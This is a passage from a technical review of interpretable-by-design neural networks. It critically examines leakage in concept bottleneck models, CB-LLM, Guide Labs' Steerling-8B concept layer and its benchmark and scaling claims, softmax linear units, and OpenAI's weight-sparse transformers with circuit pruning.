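Joint training makes leakage worse but isn't necessary for it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the training and test images included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent. With sequential training, where g never sees the odd-or-even labels, accuracy was 69 per cent. The predicted probability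 that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it contains information about the digit's shape.

Missing concepts add to the problem. In another of their experiments, the label was whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the label half the time and otherwise leave the network to guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. Jointly trained networks exceeded 90 per cent because their two concept values also carried information about the third fact. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the general condition for leakage, which is that the concepts do not fully determine the label. This is usually the case in practice. Leakage is one example of a wider pattern in which a network learns to use a readable variable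 for purposes other than the one its label describes.

### Hard concepts and side channels

The obvious remedy is to pass f *hard* concepts, which are 0 or 1, instead of *soft* ones such as 0.97. Cats and dogs would then both give (1, 1), and the network could again only guess between them. On the bird data, Havasi and colleagues found that a hard bottleneck predicted all 112 concepts correctly in 68.0 per cent of photographs. A soft joint model with λ at 0.01 did so in 0.1 per cent, yet it named the species correctly more often (82.1 per cent against 79.5).

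The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the network predict the concepts one after another, taking its earlier predictions into account each time. This let it learn, for instance, that fur and scales do not occur together. This hard model got all the concepts right in 81.4 per cent of photographs and the species right in 81.7 per cent, and corrections improved it further. By their approximate timings, it took about five times as long to train as a soft model.

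Hard concepts can leak information as well. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the digit concepts with meaningless ones, each recording only which side of a random plane an image fell on. With 100 of these, a network could tell odd digits from even ones 78 per cent of the time using hard values and 92 per cent using soft ones. Rounding leaves each concept with one bit, but 100 bits can still describe a digit fairly well, and eight are enough to give each of 200 species its own number.

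A second remedy accepts that the list of concepts is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no variables, 100 for the birds and 20 for a task that used hospital records, so that g had somewhere else to put the remaining information. When they trained with only some of the concepts, the model with a side channel was about as accurate as the leaky joint model. Users can also turn the side channel off and accept lower accuracy. To show how much the model depends on it, the researchers define a completeness score:

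C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A score of 1 means that the concepts contain all the input's information about the label, and 0.4 means that they contain 40 per cent of it. The score serves a similar purpose to Madsen and colleagues' coverage condition. Any side channel needs a score like this, because its unlabelled variables may have no meaning a person can recognise.

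Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel would also carry the labelled concepts, so that correcting "fur" would have little effect. Havasi and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their two data sets, where corrections worked nearly as well as in a model with the full set of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites them for the view that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. The claim about interpretability is fair, but Havasi and colleagues' results contradict the claim about intervention.

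### Concept embeddings and automatic labels

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2022) proposed representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number. People still see one score per concept, such as 0.97 for "fur", while f works with the vectors. The vectors improve accuracy, but they may give f information that the displayed scores lack.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that their concept embedding model identified the species correctly 76.9 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that used only the displayed scores reached 69.7 per cent, and one that used the vectors reached 75.0 per cent. When they trained on the original labels for each photograph instead of the majority vote, the gap between the model and its displayed scores grew from 7 points to 15. The displayed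 scores therefore only partly explain why the model chose a species.

The other remedy addresses the cost of annotation rather than leakage. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to replace human labels. This makes concept bottlenecks possible on large data sets that nobody has annotated, but the developer then depends on both models. GPT-3 may leave out an important concept, and CLIP is weaker in specialised fields such as medicine, where the researchers recommend human labels if they exist. The labels may also depend less on the image than they appear to. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which label-free models' concept scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after the experimenters deleted the part of the image that showed the concept.

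### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft concepts ĉ add about the label when the hard concepts c are already known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the example with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft ones leave almost none, so the leakage is almost one bit.

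Accuracy alone cannot reveal leakage, since leakage tends to raise it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore tests the concepts that should be least useful, the few whose true values correlate most weakly with the label. It trains one classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier does much better, the predicted values must contain information that the true values do not.

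*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052 and the concept embedding model 0.098, although each figure comes from a single training run. A design called ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its concepts.

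The audit by Saralajew and colleagues is the most thorough of these studies, and it casts doubt on the bird benchmark. They trained classifiers to identify species from the concepts a crowdworker had marked for each photograph, and the best was 37.5 per cent accurate. Plain bottleneck models trained on those same labels reached 58.2 per cent. The labels are noisy, and a network may detect finer differences than yes-or-no labels record, so 37.5 per cent isn't a strict ceiling. Still, much of the bottleneck models' accuracy must come from something other than the concepts as people marked them.

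The majority vote partly explains this. The species-level labels match what the crowdworker marked in a given photograph only about 82 per cent of the time, because a leg may be out of sight or a female may look different from a male. The networks of Koh and colleagues matched the species-level labels about 97 per cent of the time. To do that, a network has to predict features typical of the species even when the photograph doesn't show them. This means that it has largely recognised the species first and filled in the concepts afterwards, which is the reverse of the order given in its explanation.

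To see where the information came from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted g to computing each concept from one 33-by-33-pixel patch. The share of species that a simple classifier could identify from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, close to what the human annotations support. Adding joint training raised that share to 55 per cent but reduced the accuracy of the concepts from 90 to 71 per cent.

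Even with small patches, the network often relied on the wrong part of the image. Its evidence for head concepts was near the head 80 per cent of the time, but its evidence for body concepts was near the right part only 18 per cent of the time, and it usually used the head instead. Training on the labels for each photograph raised the figure for body concepts to 46 per cent. Blurring the relevant part of the bird changed the concept embedding model's choice of species in 19 per cent of cases, but lowered the displayed concept score by an average of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

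*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when concepts are missing, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and still respond to corrections. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but they want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. That seems right for a bird guide. In a hospital, a doctor may act on the stated reason, so there is a stronger case for using a side channel and showing the doctor how much it contributed to the prediction.

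### CB-LLM

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to language models under the name CB-LLM. The first version classifies text, for example as a positive or negative review. It places a concept layer between a small pretrained model, RoBERTa or GPT-2, and a final linear layer.

ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, for a total of between 208 and 476 per data set. A second model then scores how closely each training text matches each concept in meaning, which takes about 1.6 hours for the largest data sets. Asking a language model about every text-concept pair in one of those data sets would take 267 million queries. The concept layer learns to reproduce the scores. The final layer, in which most weights are zero, adds up the contributions of the active concepts.

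One more step corrects the scores before training by setting a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed that concept for a class other than the text's. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa on two sets of reviews (SST2 and Yelp) and two sets of texts sorted by topic.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
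| CB-LLM with the correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With the correction, CB-LLM is within 0.6 points of the ordinary model on every data set and slightly ahead on two. But the correction relies on the true class of each training text, which makes the concepts less trustworthy. Suppose a positive restaurant review complains about slow service, and ChatGPT listed "slow service" as a concept for negative reviews. The correction sets that concept's score to zero, so the network learns to mark the concept as absent even though the review mentions it. As with the species-level bird labels, the concept's score then partly reflects the class it is supposed to explain.

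Sun and colleagues also had people rate the explanations, and CB-LLM's average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier methods. Raters judged whether the texts that most activated a unit fitted its name, which is a reasonable check on the label. They also chose the better of two explanations for a prediction. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this second task measures plausibility, since the raters could not see what the model had computed, though the researchers call it a test of faithfulness.

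Generating text is harder, because no list of a few hundred concepts covers everything that the next word depends on. The second version of CB-LLM therefore has a side channel. As Gao and colleagues describe it, adversarial training removes information about the labelled concepts from that channel. A classifier is trained to detect a concept such as "toxic" in the side channel, and the main network is trained to make the classifier fail. If this works, turning down the "toxic" unit makes the output less toxic, because information about toxicity can't reach the output through the side channel. The method addresses Koh and colleagues' worry about side channels, and they had suggested an adversarial loss themselves.

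Sun and colleagues report that the generating version performs as well as ordinary models, and they built a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users control its replies. However, the adversarial step gives limited assurance, because a stronger classifier or the layers that produce the text might find a concept in the side channel that the original classifier missed. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that CB-LLM also needs an outside language model to supply its concepts, and that each set of concepts serves only one task. Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, instead uses a concept library for general text.

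## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer

CB-LLM can sort restaurant reviews with a few hundred concepts, but general text needs far more. In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model whose concept layer has more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The company trained the whole network with that layer in place from the start. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

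### How Atlas labels the training text

Training a concept layer requires text labelled with concepts, but no corpus of a trillion tokens had such labels. Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas to produce them.

The developers first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about 150 tokens long. A language model, Mistral-Small, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. For a passage about catching rare Pokémon, its tags included "video-games", "how-to" and "streaks". This produced 14 million different tags, many of which meant nearly the same thing.

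A clustering program then sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up in the same group. Mistral scored the groups for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. Mistral then gave each remaining group a short name and a one-sentence description. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts remained. They added some 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732.

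Finally, they trained a small model on 2.3 million of the chunks to assign these labels to any text. It labelled about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels are rough. Mistral also rated how strongly each concept was present in a chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The small model's labels averaged 2.94 on chunks it had not seen, and a 3 means "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues count a label as successful if it scores 2, which the judge's instructions define as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. People who rated small samples from the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which suggests that Mistral was not inflating scores for labels derived from its own tags.

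The concept names are better than the labelling. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of text labelled with a given concept, and they found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their answers. Eight raters then compared possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from neighbouring concepts 2.72 or less. Because the typical words came from the labelled text, the study shows that the names suit that text, but it does not test whether the variables inside the trained network carry the same meanings.

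### Learning to fill in masked words

Steerling is a *masked diffusion* model, so it does not predict text strictly from left to right. During training, it learns to predict a random share of the tokens, each replaced by a special mask token, from the rest. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks, predicts every position, keeps the prediction with the highest probability, and repeats this until the block is full. Each position can use information from both sides within its block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones, so the model can store its work on earlier blocks and reuse it.

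Guide Labs chose this design partly to meet its own *validity* condition. Because the network was trained on masked text, masking a word in the prompt is a fair test of how much the word mattered.

In practice the company uses a different method, *integrated gradients*. It starts from the mask's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), moves to the word's embedding in small steps, and adds up the effect on the output. Training used whole masks and whole words but never a mixture, so the condition clearly holds only at the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on the states along it.

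### How the layer splits a hidden state

At each position the transformer produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer's "known" head turns *h* into an activation between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept. Each concept also has a learned embedding of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each embedding by its activation and adding the results gives k̂, the part of *h* that the labelled concepts account for.

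A second head does the same for concepts that have no labels in advance, and its sum is û. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside hands-on test of the model, puts their number at 101,196, three times as many as the labelled ones. Whatever remains is the residual, ε:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

The scoring step multiplies h̄ by the row of weights for a token *y*, so the logit splits the same way:

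ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

To see the arithmetic, shrink the hidden state to two numbers and suppose that *h* is (3, 1) and the row for the word "goal" is (2, 1). The ordinary calculation gives a logit of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. With invented concepts, the layer might split it like this:

| Part | Activation | Embedding | Share of *h* | Added to the logit of "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
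| "Sports journalism" | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| Total | | | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

The final version of Steerling uses only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones at each position, so a reader has at most 160 terms and a residual to look at.

The residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the parts always add back up to *h*. In Barbiero's version of the code, one line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state and the next adds them back. In ordinary use, an engineer could therefore delete the concept layer, send *h* straight to the scoring step and get the same text. Gao and colleagues exclude probes from their definition of intrinsic interpretability for the same reason.

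The layer still differs from a probe in two ways. First, editing a concept changes the output. If a user sets "football" to zero and holds the residual fixed, the logit falls from 7.0 to 3.4, as the table predicts. If the program recalculated the residual, the residual would absorb the change and the logit would stay at 7.0. Second, the layer affects training. Dropout blanks out part of the residual at random, 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later, which pushes the network to produce hidden states that the concepts can rebuild. The claim that the concepts are native to the computation therefore depends more on how Guide Labs trained the network than on the equation.

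*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with a stricter bottleneck. It had no residual, so everything had to pass through the labelled and unlabelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a smaller model and kept the residual because removing it reduced the model's capability too much.

The layer gives every concept its own embedding, so researchers don't have to find the directions afterwards. Guide Labs writes that this "sidesteps superposition by construction", but the directions still overlap. Nearly 135,000 embeddings cannot all avoid overlapping in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and Guide Labs confined the unlabelled ones to 256 dimensions to save memory. As a result, changing one concept can also affect words that belong to others.

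### Four losses and teacher forcing

Nothing in the equation makes the "football" variable respond to football. That depends on training, which minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The *language modelling loss* is the usual penalty for giving the hidden words a low probability, calculated from h̄.
- The *concept loss* compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where, so the program combines the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that at least one is right: 1 − Π(1 − k). With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93.
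- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled concepts to supply whatever part of *h* the true labels leave unexplained.
- The *independence loss* penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unlabelled concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

The concept loss treats any concept that Atlas did not assign as absent, although the researchers say elsewhere that a missing label means "unknown". If Atlas does not label a passing mention of football, the loss penalises the network for detecting it.

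Steerling's concept loss on held-out text is 0.002. This low figure is hard to interpret because Atlas assigned few concepts to each chunk, an average of about eight in its own held-out test. A model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent, which means that Steerling ranks a concept that Atlas assigned above one that Atlas didn't assign about 96 times in 100.

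Early in training the activations are unreliable, so the program uses *teacher forcing*. It replaces k̂ with a version built from the true labels, and û with the remainder of *h*. It does this every time at first and then gradually less often, though it was still replacing k̂ half the time by the end of the main run. Teacher forcing steadies training. It also limits leakage, because training on the language modelling loss cannot add extra information to values that come from the labels.

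Guide Labs then phased the replacement out over a final stage of 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when the model is in use. From that point, the language modelling loss could act on the predicted activations at every step. Koh and colleagues called this joint training, and it is the method that let "fur" and "tail" reveal whether an animal was a cat. The concept loss discourages this, but none of the paper's four interpretability measures tests whether a predicted concept reveals more than its true label would.

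### The paired scaling experiments

To find out what the layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and ordinary masked diffusion models, then versions of both with the concept layer. Each of the four families had four compute budgets. At each budget they trained four to six models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and fitted a curve to estimate the best achievable loss, L*. They then fitted a power law across the budgets:

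L*(C) = a · C^α

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 13 per cent when α is −0.060 and by 15 per cent when it is −0.070. A separate formula gave an estimate of the lower limit that the loss would approach with unlimited model size and data.

| Family | Exponent α | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
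| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The researchers don't conclude that the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, although a literal reading of the results suggests it because the concept models improve faster. The concept layer takes up about 89 per cent of the weights in a network of 10 million, which handicaps the smallest models. This handicap shrinks as the networks grow, so the loss falls faster than it otherwise would. The floors are just as doubtful, since it would be strange if adding a concept layer made the same text more predictable in the long run.

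Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a "small, fixed per-backbone offset", but the fixed offset they found is in the exponent, so the ratio between the two losses keeps changing as compute grows. Their result supports the more modest claim that the penalty did not grow over the range they tested. The earlier post by Ismail and colleagues gives simpler evidence for the same claim. They trained matched pairs of models at three sizes, and the two versions' average scores on five benchmarks stayed close throughout training.

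The paper refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the paired runs span only about 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of 30. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as much as the largest pair, and has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same text. Training one would be expensive, since Steerling-8B's main training run alone used 320 graphics processors for three weeks.

Instead of training a matching ordinary model for comparison, Madsen and colleagues used the small concept models to predict Steerling's loss. The formula with a floor gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 means that Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10 per cent less probability, on average, than predicted. A plain power law gave 2.25, which was much further off. The first forecast is decent, and useful to anyone planning a larger model of the same kind. But it compares a concept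 model only with other concept models, so it cannot show what an ordinary model would have achieved with the same compute.

The researchers also report that all four of their interpretability measures improve with compute. Their forecasts for the 8B model were close on three of them. On the fourth, the independence loss, where lower is better, they say the model did better than forecast, scoring 1.55 against a prediction of 2.16 based on compute alone. A second formula, which took model size and data into account and fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62. After Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, the loss rose to 2.86, worse than both forecasts.

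### Benchmarks against six open models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on seven tests of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent. Madsen and colleagues write that every one of the six used 2 to 16 times more compute. The developers of those models have published their sizes and token counts, so the rule of six operations per weight per token provides a check:

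| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 8.0 | 1.35 | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.7 | 2 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.9 | 2 | 1.3 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 8.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3 | 4 | 2.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 8.5 | 6 | 4.7 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 8.0 | 15 | 11 | 60.0 |

The claim is wrong for three of the six models, which used less than twice Steerling's compute, and none of the six reaches 16 times. The same passage says that Steerling beats models "trained at comparable budgets", which could not be true if every rival had used at least twice as much. Guide Labs had earlier given the range as 2 to 10 times.

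Steerling beats two models, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, and its lead over them comes from one test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 44.4 per cent, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Before the final training stage, which included a lot of mathematics, it had scored 14.0. Without the two mathematics tests, Steerling averages 61.8 per cent, LLaMA2 64.0 and DeepSeek 64.3.

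LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling, because it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights. It used 1.7 times the compute and scored ten points higher, or about four without the mathematics tests. The gap was wider between the versions trained to follow instructions, which were compared on a somewhat different set of six tests. LLaDA scored 54.7 per cent and Steerling 33.6. The two models were trained on different text, so the concept layer may account for little of the difference. Steerling's results are respectable for its training budget, but they can't show how much performance it loses by being interpretable.

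Some of the lost performance had other causes. During the main run, a schedule gradually raised the share of hidden tokens towards 80 per cent. Once more than about half the tokens were hidden, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, began to fall, and they eventually dropped a quarter below their peak. Madsen and colleagues blame the schedule, which had looked slightly better than the alternative in small trials. In the last stage they returned to a uniform spread of masking levels and added more mathematics and code, and the MMLU score recovered from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent.

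### Steering the model through its concepts

If the concepts control the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. To *steer* Steerling towards a concept, the program adds the concept's embedding to the hidden states from a chosen layer of the transformer onwards. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the resulting text and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either one is low.

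| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The first three rows are for the model at the end of its main run. Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it damaged the writing, so prompting worked better overall. Steering failed altogether for about a third of the less frequent concepts, whose activations in the concept layer stayed near zero no matter how strong the steering was.

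The researchers attribute the failure to the absence of such a push during training, so by their own validity condition it was not a fair intervention. The design makes the failure possible because the weights that detect a concept are separate from the embedding that represents it. Writing the embedding of "football" into the hidden state therefore does not necessarily activate the football detector.

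In the final stage, Guide Labs therefore paused ordinary training four times to teach the model to respond to injected concepts. One extra loss rewarded the model for activating a concept when its embedding was injected, and another rewarded it for producing words typical of that concept. In a separate trial, adding these sessions raised the steering score from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly changed the benchmark results. The finished base model scored 1.148, almost as high as prompting had scored before the extra training. Because the second loss directly rewards the right vocabulary, some of the improvement comes from a newly learned response to injection and is weaker evidence about what the concepts do in normal use.

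Suppressing a concept is also awkward. The program pushes the hidden state away from the concept and lowers the scores of words associated with it. When the researchers subtracted the embedding for "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their weights pointed in the opposite direction to the embedding. The researchers now lower only the scores of words that the concept would raise.

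### What a concept contribution of 0.876 means

For coverage, the condition that named variables must account for enough of the prediction, Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876. They average this fraction over held-out text:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) ÷ (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

In the worked example, the labelled concepts add 4.1 to the logit of "goal", the unlabelled one adds 2.0 and the residual adds 0.9. The contribution of the labelled and unlabelled concepts together is 6.1 ÷ 7.0, or 0.87, about the same as Steerling's. If the labelled concepts had added 0.1 and the unlabelled one 6.0, the contribution would still be 0.87. The figure therefore sets an upper limit on the labelled concepts' share, but no lower limit.

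The reconstruction loss makes this a serious problem, because it trains the unlabelled concepts to supply everything that the labels miss. A model could therefore get a very high score while relying mostly on unlabelled concepts. Another problem is that the score uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the net change comes entirely from the residual, yet the concepts' measured contribution is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

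In a more direct test, Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model, and performance on several benchmarks fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on the residual, at least on those tasks. It seems slightly at odds with the finding that a model built without a residual was much worse, but a network may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. However, the test left all the unlabelled concepts in place. Removing those as well would show how much the model can do with only the 33,732 named concepts.

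The unlabelled concepts may still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them by finding the words whose scores each embedding raises most. But this names the variables after training, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders, so Steerling depends on post-hoc interpretation for three quarters of its concepts. Its advantage over an ordinary model is that each variable's effect on the logits is known exactly, even if people have to guess what the variable means.

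A language model scored how well the words that each labelled concept promotes fit the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, so the typical name is a fair but imprecise description.

### Below the concept layer

The transformer remains as hard to interpret as any other. If Steerling answers a mathematics problem with "42" and the layer attributes the answer to "arithmetic" and "word problems", the user learns what the passage was about, but not how the model calculated the number or whether it guessed. Most Atlas concepts are topics, so they are better suited to explaining word choice than reasoning.

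Madsen and colleagues never promised to explain the whole model, and they call the fixed library of topics and the additive layer "first instantiations, not settled directions". Ismail and colleagues partly explain the transformer by applying integrated gradients to a concept's activation to find which words in the prompt raised it. A user can then trace the word "striker" to "football" and then to "goal". The step from "football" to "goal" is exact arithmetic, but the step from "striker" to "football" is only an estimate of influence. That estimate has the weakness at the halfway points described earlier, and it doesn't show what happens between the prompt and the concept.

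Guide Labs also advertises tracing outputs to training data, and in its release announcement it refers to the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues claim much less in the paper. The system searches the labelled chunks for ones that resemble the output, and they say they aren't measuring whether those chunks influenced the model.

Outside assessments are mixed. Barbiero, who gave feedback on the Steerling paper, treats the model as a frontier example of interpretable design, but he aims to draw the architecture clearly, not to test its explanations. In *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, simulus compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output, and objects that training a network to match labels could make it look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions".

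The objection is too strong if it concerns the last step, where changing an activation and holding the rest fixed changes the logits by a known amount. It is more convincing if "decisions" means what the transformer does earlier. The transformer could compute an answer first and then activate whichever concepts fit it, much as the bird networks seem to have identified the species before the attributes, and the logit equation would still be exact.

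## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Steerling's concept layer leaves the transformer below it as hard to interpret as before. Another approach does not supply a list of concepts but changes the transformer's own units or connections, which is meant to make them easier to interpret and let people trace a computation through them. Researchers at Anthropic changed the units in 2022. In 2025, a team at OpenAI changed the connections by training small language models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero.

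### Softmax linear units

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer consists of *neurons*, each of which produces one number. An activation function then adjusts these numbers, usually one neuron at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one that makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the layer's neuron values. If four neurons have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), they keep roughly those values, but if they have the values (1, 1, 1, 1), each falls to a quarter. Because features spread over many neurons shrink more than features stored in one, training favors giving each feature its own neuron.

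This change alone made a model perform only as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. With that step, models of up to 50 billion weights performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To test readability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They looked at the text that activated the neuron most and marked it as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

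The LayerNorm that restored performance also undid part of the design. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the values share:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

A feature that SoLU has shrunk can return to full strength after the LayerNorm that follows. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm, especially where the neuron was only weakly active. They did not appear in the readability test because it used the strongest activations from before the LayerNorm.

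Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to read and hid others. They still considered SoLU an improvement, but later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the test.

### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) restricts the connections between units instead. (This is the OpenAI team, not the Gao and Meng team behind the ACL survey.) The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, called *channels*, and all were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models.

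After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights and a step leaves them at 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. The program still calculates an update for every weight at the next step, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights that were kept. Training begins with all the weights in use, and the number allowed falls steadily over the first half of the run.

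A neuron in a sparse network reads from only a few channels, rather than every channel as in an ordinary network. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to store each concept in one channel or a few. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network, which helps slightly to keep concepts in few channels.

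OpenAI's researchers made one exception to sparsity, a full table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the token just before it. People can read the table directly, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to encode which tokens usually follow each other.

### How pruning finds a circuit

A network with millions of nonzero weights is still too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must use `.add` if a variable is a set and `+=` if the variable is a string.

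A *node* is the smallest unit they consider, such as one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another thus makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do the job:

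1. It gives every node a switch, which has the same setting for all prompts and all positions in the text.
2. When a switch is off, the program fixes the node at its average activation over the training text. This is called *mean ablation*.
3. The program adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. A switch that jumps from off to on gives calculus no slope to follow, so the program borrows the slope of a smooth curve.
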